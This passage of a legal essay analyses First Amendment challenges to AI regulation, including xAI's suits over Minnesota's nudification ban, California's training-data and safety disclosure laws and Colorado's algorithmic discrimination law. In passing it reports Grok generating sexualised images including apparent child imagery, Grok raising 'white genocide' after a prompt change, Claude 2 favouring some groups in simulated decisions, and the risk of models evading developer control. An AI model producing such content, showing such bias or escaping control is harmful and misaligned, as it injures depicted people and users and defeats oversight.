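xAI's challenge to Minnesota concerns a harm that is just as concrete. In May 2026 Minnesota became the first US state to ban AI tools that "nudify" people, and the EU began to apply a ban of its own that December. Minnesota's law covers an image that shows an intimate part missing from the original photo of an identifiable person, if the image is realistic enough for a reasonable viewer to believe it. A company that lets users make such images can face a penalty of up to $500,000. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The same statement cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

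xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest but says that the law is overbroad. It argues that the definition covers shirtless men and people in swimwear. Gizmodo reports one of its examples, an AI-made picture of two well-known politicians, J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objects that the law has no exception for people who consent or for images of political or artistic value. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and FIRE had concerns about the law's reach too, as Klasfeld reported in *Saturday Rewind* (2026).

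The law also imposes strict liability, so a company could be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing or had tried to prevent it, as the law professor Jeff Kosseff explained on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they had not read. The Court reasoned that cautious booksellers would then sell only books they had inspected. An AI company could similarly block many lawful pictures to avoid one expensive mistake.

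In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that the law is content-neutral because it regulates a tool. This is unconvincing, since nobody can tell whether the law applies without looking at what an image depicts. On satire, the state argues more convincingly that the law doesn't cover obvious parody, because a viewer would not believe it, and that people may still make other images by hand in Photoshop. But some satire is realistic, and a believable picture of a shirtless governor could be both political and illegal.

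The state has two stronger arguments. First, xAI is challenging the whole law, so under *Moody* it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Many of the images at issue are child sexual abuse material, which the First Amendment does not protect. Second, Minnesota argues that its older laws act too late. A victim suffers harm as soon as someone makes the image, and more than half of victims don't know who made it. A similar argument supports making a model refuse weapons requests instead of waiting to punish its users.

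The law isn't viewpoint-based on its face, even if it is overbroad. It covers fake nudes whether they are flattering or humiliating, and whether they depict a Democrat or a Republican.

The Justice Department filed a statement in August that helped xAI but took no position on whether the judge should block the law. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Gizmodo adds that the department objected to a patchwork of state regulations. These arguments mainly concern who should regulate AI and how much, and they would apply equally to a state law on weapons.

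Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. He faulted xAI's delay and found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" in the state's favour, but left the First Amendment question for later (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day. Five days later, Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

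The federal appeals court in St. Louis suspended Minnesota's AI nudification ban on October 2, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, partly because the challenger had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI's delay was much shorter. The judges may also have found xAI's free speech argument persuasive, but their one-sentence order is poor evidence of that.

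### Advice that may harm the listener

A ban on fake nudes protects the person in the picture, while rules on self-harm protect the chatbot's user. The Colorado counselling law in *Chiles v. Salazar* similarly protected the client, and the Supreme Court treated it as viewpoint-based despite the state's evidence of harm. After *Chiles*, a state can use such evidence to argue that its rule on advice passes a demanding test, but not to avoid the test.

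The decision leaves other ways to deal with bad advice. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category, but it accepted that states may allow malpractice suits. A patient who sues must normally prove that careless advice caused an injury, whereas Colorado had banned one kind of advice for everyone in advance. Justice Kagan's separate opinion in *Chiles* also leaves room for rules that restrict a subject without favouring a side.

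California's SB 243, which took effect in 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning those designed for ongoing social relationships. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

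The crisis referral is the least troubling part because it only adds a phone number to the conversation. The duty to prevent "content" is riskier. A broad reading could stop a chatbot from discussing *Romeo and Juliet* or comforting someone whose brother has died by suicide. The duty is much narrower if it covers only encouragement and practical methods, but a ban on encouragement formally favors one viewpoint, since it lets a chatbot say that a user should live but not that the user should die.

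A court would probably find the state's interest in preventing suicide compelling, but that interest did not justify every part of an older Minnesota law. William Melchert-Dinkel had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's bans on "encouraging" and "advising" suicide because they could cover general discussion of the subject. It upheld the ban on "assisting" suicide, even when someone assists by telling a particular person how to do it.

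A self-harm rule for chatbots could draw the same line that the uplift ban draws for weapons. It could bar a model from giving methods to a user who seems at risk, or from encouraging that user to self-harm, while leaving the model free to argue about assisted dying. Assisted dying is a matter of political dispute, and California itself lets some terminally ill adults obtain lethal drugs. A law that allowed chatbots to argue only against it would have much the same defect as Colorado's law.

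SB 243 is easier to defend than Minnesota's nudification ban in one respect, because it requires operators to maintain a protocol and does not make them automatically liable for each harmful answer. Operators therefore have less reason to block every conversation that mentions death.

### What the federal bills would let the government block

State laws on the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely mainly on disclosure. Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), though none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous models.

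The proposals differ in how much control they give the regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

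Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for models as an "administrative" prior restraint, which gets more lenient treatment than the classic kind if the government follows fair procedures. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court also required officials who license speech to follow "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Birmingham, Alabama, had let its officials refuse a parade permit if public "safety", "morals" or "convenience" required it, so the Court reversed the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without one.

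Whether the federal bills could apply to opinions therefore depends mostly on how the final law, or the regulator, defines "dangerous". If the definition covers models that can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid, evaluators can test for those abilities without considering the political views a model expresses. But if it covers any threat to "public safety" or "national security", a regulator could object to a model that persuades people to oppose a war. The FRONTIER Act would need an especially careful definition because it has no binding safety standards to limit the power it gives to block models. The MONITOR Act would also need a careful definition, since a company waiting for approval has a strong incentive to please the regulator.

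The SAFE AI Act's liability rule raises the narrower question of whether an "action" includes something a model writes. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers has clearly acted against a third party, but a chatbot that tells voters the hospital should close has only expressed an opinion. Congress could settle the question by excluding persuasion from the definition. The proposed limits on capability growth are the furthest from viewpoint control, as long as the regulator measures what models can do and applies the same limits to every developer.

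## When does a disclosure rule make a company take a side?

A duty to refuse weapons requests removes words from a model's answers, but two of the eight test cases require someone to add information: the notice that a model is an AI and the published summary of its training data. American courts distrust orders to speak almost as much as orders to keep quiet, even when the required information is true. They are more lenient mainly when a business must give its customers facts, so a disclosure rule is much safer in court if a company can obey it without expressing an opinion.

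### The right not to speak

During the Second World War, West Virginia expelled schoolchildren who refused to salute the flag, among them Jehovah's Witnesses who considered it idolatry. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled for the children. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official can prescribe "what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion ...".

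George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, spent 15 days in jail for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his New Hampshire number plate. The Court sided with him in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), although few people would have thought the state motto expressed the driver's own beliefs.

In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court applied the same principle to paid work. Lorie Smith, a designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. The state's anti-discrimination law would have required her to make those too. The majority held that the websites would be Smith's own expression, so Colorado could not compel her to make them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought Colorado was regulating a sale and not a message.

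If developers speak through their models, these cases would be a serious obstacle to a rule that a model must uphold "core socialist values". A required disclosure is clearly the developer's speech, because the developer writes it.

### The exception for commercial facts

The right not to speak has exceptions for businesses, so a state can make a brewer print the alcohol content on a bottle. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, advertised in Ohio newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because a business has little interest in keeping such a fact from its customers.

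*Zauderer* review, named after this case, is the lenient test for disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. The stricter alternative is the commercial version of intermediate scrutiny, which comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In that case, the Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities promoting the use of electricity because the ban went further than saving energy required. *Central Hudson* was about a restriction, but some judges apply its test to disclosures too. Sokhansanj and Arnold also describe a minority view that *Zauderer* covers only corrections of misleading advertising. On that view, the lenient test would never apply to an AI company that had misled nobody.

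The word "uncontroversial" became much more important after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

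California also made unlicensed centres disclose that they had no medical licence. This was a plain fact about the centres themselves, but the Court thought the rule was too burdensome and that the state had shown little need for it. A billboard with the two-word message "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement, in some places in as many as 13 languages. A rule requiring a true, neutral notice can therefore still fail if the notice drowns out the speaker's own message.

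### Which warnings are uncontroversial?

Lower courts have had to decide how much disagreement makes a fact controversial. Berkeley, California, required shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a trouser or shirt pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the notice in 2019. The court acknowledged that people disagreed about whether phone radiation is dangerous, but it did not think the notice made shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". Judge Michelle Friedland dissented in part because she thought ordinary customers would read the notice as a claim that carrying phones in pockets is unsafe.

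The same court rejected California's cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy food, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. An agency of the World Health Organization had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. California offered a longer warning that mentioned both findings, but the court still found the subject too controversial for *Zauderer* to apply.

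All three warnings concerned disputed health risks, but the Berkeley notice referred to a federal limit that anyone could look up, while the cancer warnings conveyed a conclusion about danger that many scientists rejected. Legislators can apply this distinction to AI, although it is a fine one. A notice that a model exceeded a published threshold in a named test resembles the Berkeley notice, and a notice that the model "may endanger humanity" resembles the glyphosate warning.

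The glyphosate ruling also gives companies a reason to pay experts to disagree, since a dispute among experts can be enough to defeat a warning. Courts limit this problem by looking for disagreement among reputable sources, but many reputable experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Making a platform describe its own rules

California's AB 587 made social media companies report to the state on how they moderate posts. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, companies had to say how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give statistics on posts flagged in those categories. Elon Musk's social network, X, sued over the law.

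In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reporting rule was probably unconstitutional. It accepted that a state might require a platform to publish its existing terms of service. But AB 587 made a company restate its rules using the state's categories, and so reveal its opinions on subjects such as racism and radicalisation. Even a company that answered "we have no definition of hate speech" would have revealed something about its politics. The court treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

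X had less success against a similar law in New York. On August 26, 2026, a federal judge dismissed its challenge to a requirement that platforms disclose how they monitor hate speech, extremism, harassment, foreign political interference and disinformation, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X* (2026). California's law also lists all five subjects, so the choice of subjects cannot explain the different results.

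New York judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and they have a different precedent in *Volokh v. James*. That case concerns another New York law, which requires social networks to publish a policy on handling reports of hateful conduct. In 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, thought the law would probably be valid if a network could describe its own policy, but not if the network had to use the state's definition of hateful conduct. It asked New York's highest court which reading was correct. A divided court chose the first reading, which would probably save the law, as Mann and Polster explain in *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* (2026).

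Both appeals courts object to making a company describe itself in the government's terms. A state can meet that objection fairly easily by asking a company for its existing rules in its own words. The reports would then be harder to compare, because one platform may call "hate speech" what another calls "harassment".

### xAI's case against California

The same debate applies to AB 2013, an AI law that took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to provide a summary of the system's training data, including for models released since the start of 2022. Each summary must address twelve topics. Most are descriptive, such as who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or synthetic data (data generated by another program). The developer must also say whether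 the data include copyrighted material.

The developer does not have to release the data. The law does not define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. It also has no enforcement section, so the state would probably rely on its general law against unfair competition. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries without suing.

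xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets and was too vague, and that it compelled speech. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the complaint's description of AB 2013 as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Neither the secrecy claim nor the vagueness claim depends on whether the law favours a viewpoint, but xAI's speech claim did. The company said that California wanted to expose data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and was indirectly trying to influence the opinions of xAI's models by targeting the data that went into them.

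Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal found that the phrase about biases came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the text suggested a plan to regulate or censor models. A customer might simply want to know whether a model had learned from medical research. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but Bernal thought they were entitled to do so.

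That seems right for most of the law. None of the twelve topics covers political leaning. Ceron and colleagues had to classify the documents to measure their leaning, which a list of sources and dates would not have shown.

Two topics come closer to opinion. A developer must explain how its datasets further the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified the data. An explanation for removing duplicates or spam is uncontroversial, but if the developer removed news articles because it considered them slanted, the explanation would be an editorial judgment of the kind that *X Corp.* protected. A developer could probably avoid much of the problem by writing "quality control", but the summary would then tell users very little.

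Bernal classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products, and was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial. But Bernal noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and so applied *Central Hudson*. California had not clearly won under that test. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", because later evidence might show that high-level summaries were of little use to consumers or that the state had demanded more than it needed.

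### The appeal

xAI appealed, and the briefs ask for different tests. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the lenient standard. Transformer warns that a broad win for the company could also endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all require disclosures about AI safety.

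In July, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. According to the brief, xAI argues that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, and that xAI has no economic reason to publish its data sources. The nonprofit replies that tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings either. This is a good reply because a disclosure law would be pointless if it covered only what companies already wanted to say.

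xAI also compares AB 2013 to the law in *X Corp.* The nonprofit answers that xAI can write its summary in its own words and add any explanation it likes. It compares the summary to a list of ingredients, and points out that xAI's lawyers had themselves compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data were trade secrets. The comparison works for the speech claim but does not settle the secrecy claim, because a food company must list its ingredients without having to publish its recipe.

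The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free speech organisation's separate brief, which also supports relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products. California's own brief relies on the state's interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's support for the law matters somewhat, because it suggests that some defenders of speech consider the public's ignorance about AI a greater danger than the burden on developers.

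The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so the law remains in force.

### Measurements and predictions

Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, about two California climate laws. SB 253 makes large companies report greenhouse gas emissions, which regulators divide into three "scopes". SB 261 makes companies report how climate change may affect their finances. *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the court reached different results for different parts of the laws.

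| Requirement | What a company must report | Test | Preliminary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably valid |
| SB 253, scope 3 | Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict scrutiny | Probably invalid |
| SB 261 | Its climate-related financial risks and its response to them | Strict scrutiny | Probably invalid |

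The court thought a company could report its own emissions without accepting blame for them or endorsing California's climate policy. SB 261 was different because it required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. Morrison Foerster's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), adds that the law required judgments about how climate change should influence a company's strategy.

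Scope 3 failed for another reason. A company would have had to collect figures from other businesses or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought the results were too unreliable and too remote from investors' decisions. Training data also comes largely from other people, such as newspapers and website owners, but a developer has already collected the data and knows more about it than anyone else. Most of what AB 2013 requires therefore resembles the emissions reports that survived.

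*Sanchez* is still a fragile precedent. One of the three judges partly dissented, and The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that either side may ask the full court to rehear the appeal. The panel did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied to the emissions reports, because it thought they passed the harder test. A panel that upheld AB 2013 could leave the question open in the same way.

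### "I am an AI"

A notice that a chatbot is an AI is the easiest disclosure to defend. It states a fact about the company's own product, and users are deceived if they mistake the chatbot for a person, so the notice fits even the narrowest reading of *Zauderer*. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to give this notice if a reasonable user might believe they are talking to a human. New York requires companion chatbots to give it at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement.

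*NIFLA* limits how often and how prominently a law can require a company to repeat the notice. A reminder every three hours is not a great burden, but a paragraph-long notice before every sentence could make a chatbot unusable for fiction or language practice.

A disclosure's wording matters more than its frequency. SB 243 also makes operators tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". That is an assessment of the product, not a fact about how it works, though few parents would object to it. An operator could challenge it as the makers of glyphosate challenged the cancer warning. A state that ordered chatbots to say "I have no feelings" would go further, because philosophers disagree about whether machines could have feelings. Requiring "I am not a human" instead would give users the protection they need and leave that question open.

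A separate California law bans using a bot to influence a purchase or a vote by deceiving people into thinking it is human. The commercial exception clearly applies to purchases. Votes are a harder case, because the person behind a political bot isn't selling anything and the Supreme Court has protected anonymous campaign leaflets. But the rule would still be neutral between viewpoints, because a notice that a program wrote a message need not identify the person who ran it or favour that person's opponents.

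### Publishing the system prompt

Anthropic already publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025 after the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Users could not check such an explanation while the prompt was secret, which is a fair argument for requiring every developer to publish its system prompts.

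A law requiring developers to publish the exact text of their system prompts would compel a factual disclosure without imposing the state's vocabulary. The Ninth Circuit's remarks in *X Corp.* about existing terms of service also support such a law. But terms of service are addressed to customers, while a system prompt contains private instructions. If a developer tells its model never to take a position on abortion, the prompt resembles an editor's memo to reporters, and a newspaper would have a strong objection to a law requiring it to publish such memos.

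The more developers insist that a model expresses their editorial choices, the easier it is to argue that its system prompt is an editorial document, but the harder it is to describe the model as an ordinary product. California could answer that even editorial companies can be required to make some disclosures. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that courts should ask whether required explanations of content moderation "unduly burden expression", and cited *Zauderer*.

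The burden would depend on who has to publish its prompt. A developer that runs one popular chatbot can do so without much trouble, and if the law allows redactions, it can withhold a sentence that would help attackers. A rule covering every shop and school that writes instructions for a model would be much harder to justify.

Lawmakers could also turn this rule into a viewpoint dispute by requiring only part of the prompt. If a state required only the instructions about race, gender and elections, developers would have to decide which instructions concern those subjects and defend themselves on the topics the state had chosen. Such a rule would be close to AB 587. Developers have fewer judgments to make when they must disclose the whole prompt, even though they reveal more. Also requiring them to explain why each instruction is "fair" would eliminate this advantage.

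### Safety frameworks and risk assessments

California's SB 53 covers developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. The largest of them must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply and how they protect its weights from theft. Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements.

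The framework requirement is fairly easy to defend because the framework describes what a company does, in the company's own words. Even if SB 53 makes a developer write the policy before it can describe it, a state may likewise require a factory to have a fire plan and then show it to people. xAI's framework is dated December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. A report that a model's weights were stolen, or that a model caused an injury, also describes something that has happened.

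Requirements to assess risk are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children, because the law required businesses "to opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. Those reports were confidential, so letting developers send their assessments to an agency instead of publishing them would not be enough to protect SB 53. After *Sanchez*, a developer could also argue that SB 53 forces it to predict an uncertain future. Many of the disasters that SB 53 covers also require a terrorist or hacker to misuse the model, which resembles the third-party conduct in scope 3.

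SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control. Some researchers think this is among the most important dangers of AI, while others think it is science fiction. A developer that agrees with the second group must still explain how it assesses the danger.

California can reasonably answer that SB 53 asks about deaths and damage from a company's own product, while SB 261 asked about new legislation and companies' reputations. SB 53 also lets developers choose their thresholds and conclude that the risk is low. Developers do not have to classify anyone's opinions as harmful in their assessments, a requirement that was the main problem with the law on children. If SB 53 had asked developers to assess the risk that their models spread "misinformation" or "extremism", it would have repeated the mistake in AB 587.

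SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A state can normally punish a company for lying about its test results, but a prediction that AI will never escape human control is different because nobody can yet prove it false. The law exempts statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. This helps, but officials still have to decide which forecasts are reasonable.

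*X Corp.* suggests that an assessment does not become a mere fact once a company has written it, and that SB 53 therefore can't be defended as only making the company publish an existing document. The Ninth Circuit treated a platform's reasons for its moderation policies as opinions, even though those reasons also exist before the platform reports them.

Measurements are the safest part of an assessment to make a company disclose. "The model completed 40 of 100 virology tasks" resembles a figure for a factory's emissions, whereas "the model poses an acceptable risk" resembles the forecasts in SB 261. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. A state could name the tests and require developers to publish the scores, without requiring an overall verdict.

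Scores alone would be less useful, since most readers do not know whether 40 out of 100 is alarming. The state could ask its own scientists to explain the results to the public. The state would then be giving its own judgment, which the First Amendment allows, and a developer that disagreed could publish a reply.

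## Does a duty to be truthful, neutral or non-discriminatory avoid taking a side?

Disclosure laws mostly don't regulate a model's answers, but a duty to be truthful, neutral or non-discriminatory does. Those who write such duties usually say that they favour nobody. Critics dispute that claim for two recent American mandates. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", which xAI calls an attempt to impose the state's ideology. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, proposed to treat hidden ideological steering of AI as deception, and critics say much the same about that proposal.

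### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's SB 24-205 applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about the state's residents, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and healthcare. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours someone because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. They also had to publish a statement on how they managed the risk. If they discovered that a system had probably discriminated, they had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

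The word "impact" means that a company could break the law without intending to. Governor Jared Polis, who signed the bill with reservations, objected that laws against discrimination generally focus on intent. But American employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). In that case, the Supreme Court stopped a power company from requiring a high school diploma for jobs that did not need one, because the rule excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. A hiring model can also discriminate unintentionally by copying patterns from a company's past choices.

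The law made an exception for using AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could, for example, use a model to find colleges where it might recruit more female engineers.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the exception was "textbook viewpoint discrimination", because Colorado targeted only what it saw as the wrong kind of unequal impact. The company said that it designs Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking" and that the law would force it to promote the state's views on racial justice instead. It also argued that the law was vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional rule against unequal treatment by a state.

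The US Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The department relied on equal protection and argued that the law "compels discrimination", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The usual argument for such a claim is that a company afraid of unequal results will adjust its decisions by race to even them out. The claim doesn't depend on whether Grok's answers are speech, so the department did not have to take a position on that.

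### A hiring decision and an answer about hiring

Colorado has not yet had to defend the law in detail, because the parties agreed to pause the case. It would most naturally argue that it was regulating discriminatory conduct. The Supreme Court has long allowed laws against discrimination to restrict words that carry out a discriminatory act. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still count as a regulation of conduct.

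*Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973) shows a limit on that power. A newspaper had printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, and the Court upheld an order against the practice. But the Court said the newspaper could still publish its opinions on the order and on whether employers should be free to prefer one sex.

The same distinction works for a model. If a model gives women lower scores for engineering jobs and an employer relies on them, the scores are part of a hiring decision, while the same model's answer to a student who asks why few engineers are women is not. SB 24-205 covered the scores but not the answer, because it applied only to content about a particular consumer that somebody used as a basis for a decision.

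*Chiles v. Salazar* is a partial obstacle to Colorado's defence, because the Supreme Court refused in that case to treat a counsellor's words as conduct. But the state feared there that the words would harm the client who heard them, whereas a low score harms an applicant when an employer acts on it, even if the applicant never sees it.

xAI has a better argument about material that lies between a score and an opinion. The law covered "any content" that someone used as a basis for a decision. xAI reads this to include interview questions, summaries of writing samples and even a spreadsheet of applicants' grades. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know which conversations will end up in a hiring file. To be safe, it might change what the model tells everyone about race or sex, including the student. Colorado could have reduced this risk by limiting the developer's duty to systems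 built to rank or score people, and leaving employers responsible for the rest.

The viewpoint claim is weaker. The exception for diversity covered the act of recruiting more widely, and a model could have argued against diversity programmes without breaking the law. The exception did favour one reason for widening an applicant pool over others, but that objection is mainly about how the state treated different employers and applicants, so it fits an equal protection claim better than a speech claim.

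Some of xAI's evidence also supports the law. The complaint cites research by Anthropic in which Claude 2, an old model, favoured women and non-white people in some simulated decisions. Colorado's definition of discrimination protected men and white people too, as federal employment law does. A lender whose model preferred non-white borrowers could have violated SB 24-205. The exception would not have helped, because it covered widening a pool of applicants, not choosing among them.

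### The replacement law

On April 27, the magistrate judge approved the agreement to pause the case (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). The order protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI must file that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting final rules. The order also covers any replacement law that legislators passed in the same session.

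They passed one within weeks. SB 26-189 replaced the old law on May 14 and will apply from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The bill resembled a state working group's proposal for a much narrower law focused on transparency and notice (Law and the Workplace, *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, 2026). In early October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the new rules on October 26 and that enforcement was still suspended.

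The court has therefore not decided whether SB 24-205 was viewpoint-based, and it may never need to. xAI can amend its complaint to challenge the replacement law. If that law mainly requires notices, much of the case will depend on the rules about compelled disclosure.

### The FTC's theory of deception

President Trump had already singled out Colorado's law in his December 2025 Executive Order 14365. He warned in the order that banning algorithmic discrimination might force models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It told the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

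The FTC (2026) published its proposed statement on July 1, after a 2–0 vote. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. Customers therefore expect truthful answers and "have no basis to believe" that a system serves hidden ideological aims (quoted in Reed Smith, *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*). By this reasoning, a company that steers its model towards such aims without telling customers is likely to deceive them.

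The FTC argues that a company that changes its model's answers to satisfy a state can still deceive its customers, so obeying state law is no defence. Because a state may not require what federal law forbids, the FTC concludes that federal law overrides, or pre-empts, the state's rule.

Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists the FTC's examples of steering, which include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Honest mistakes don't count as steering, and the FTC has no objection to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. A duty to refuse help with biological weapons would therefore probably be safe.

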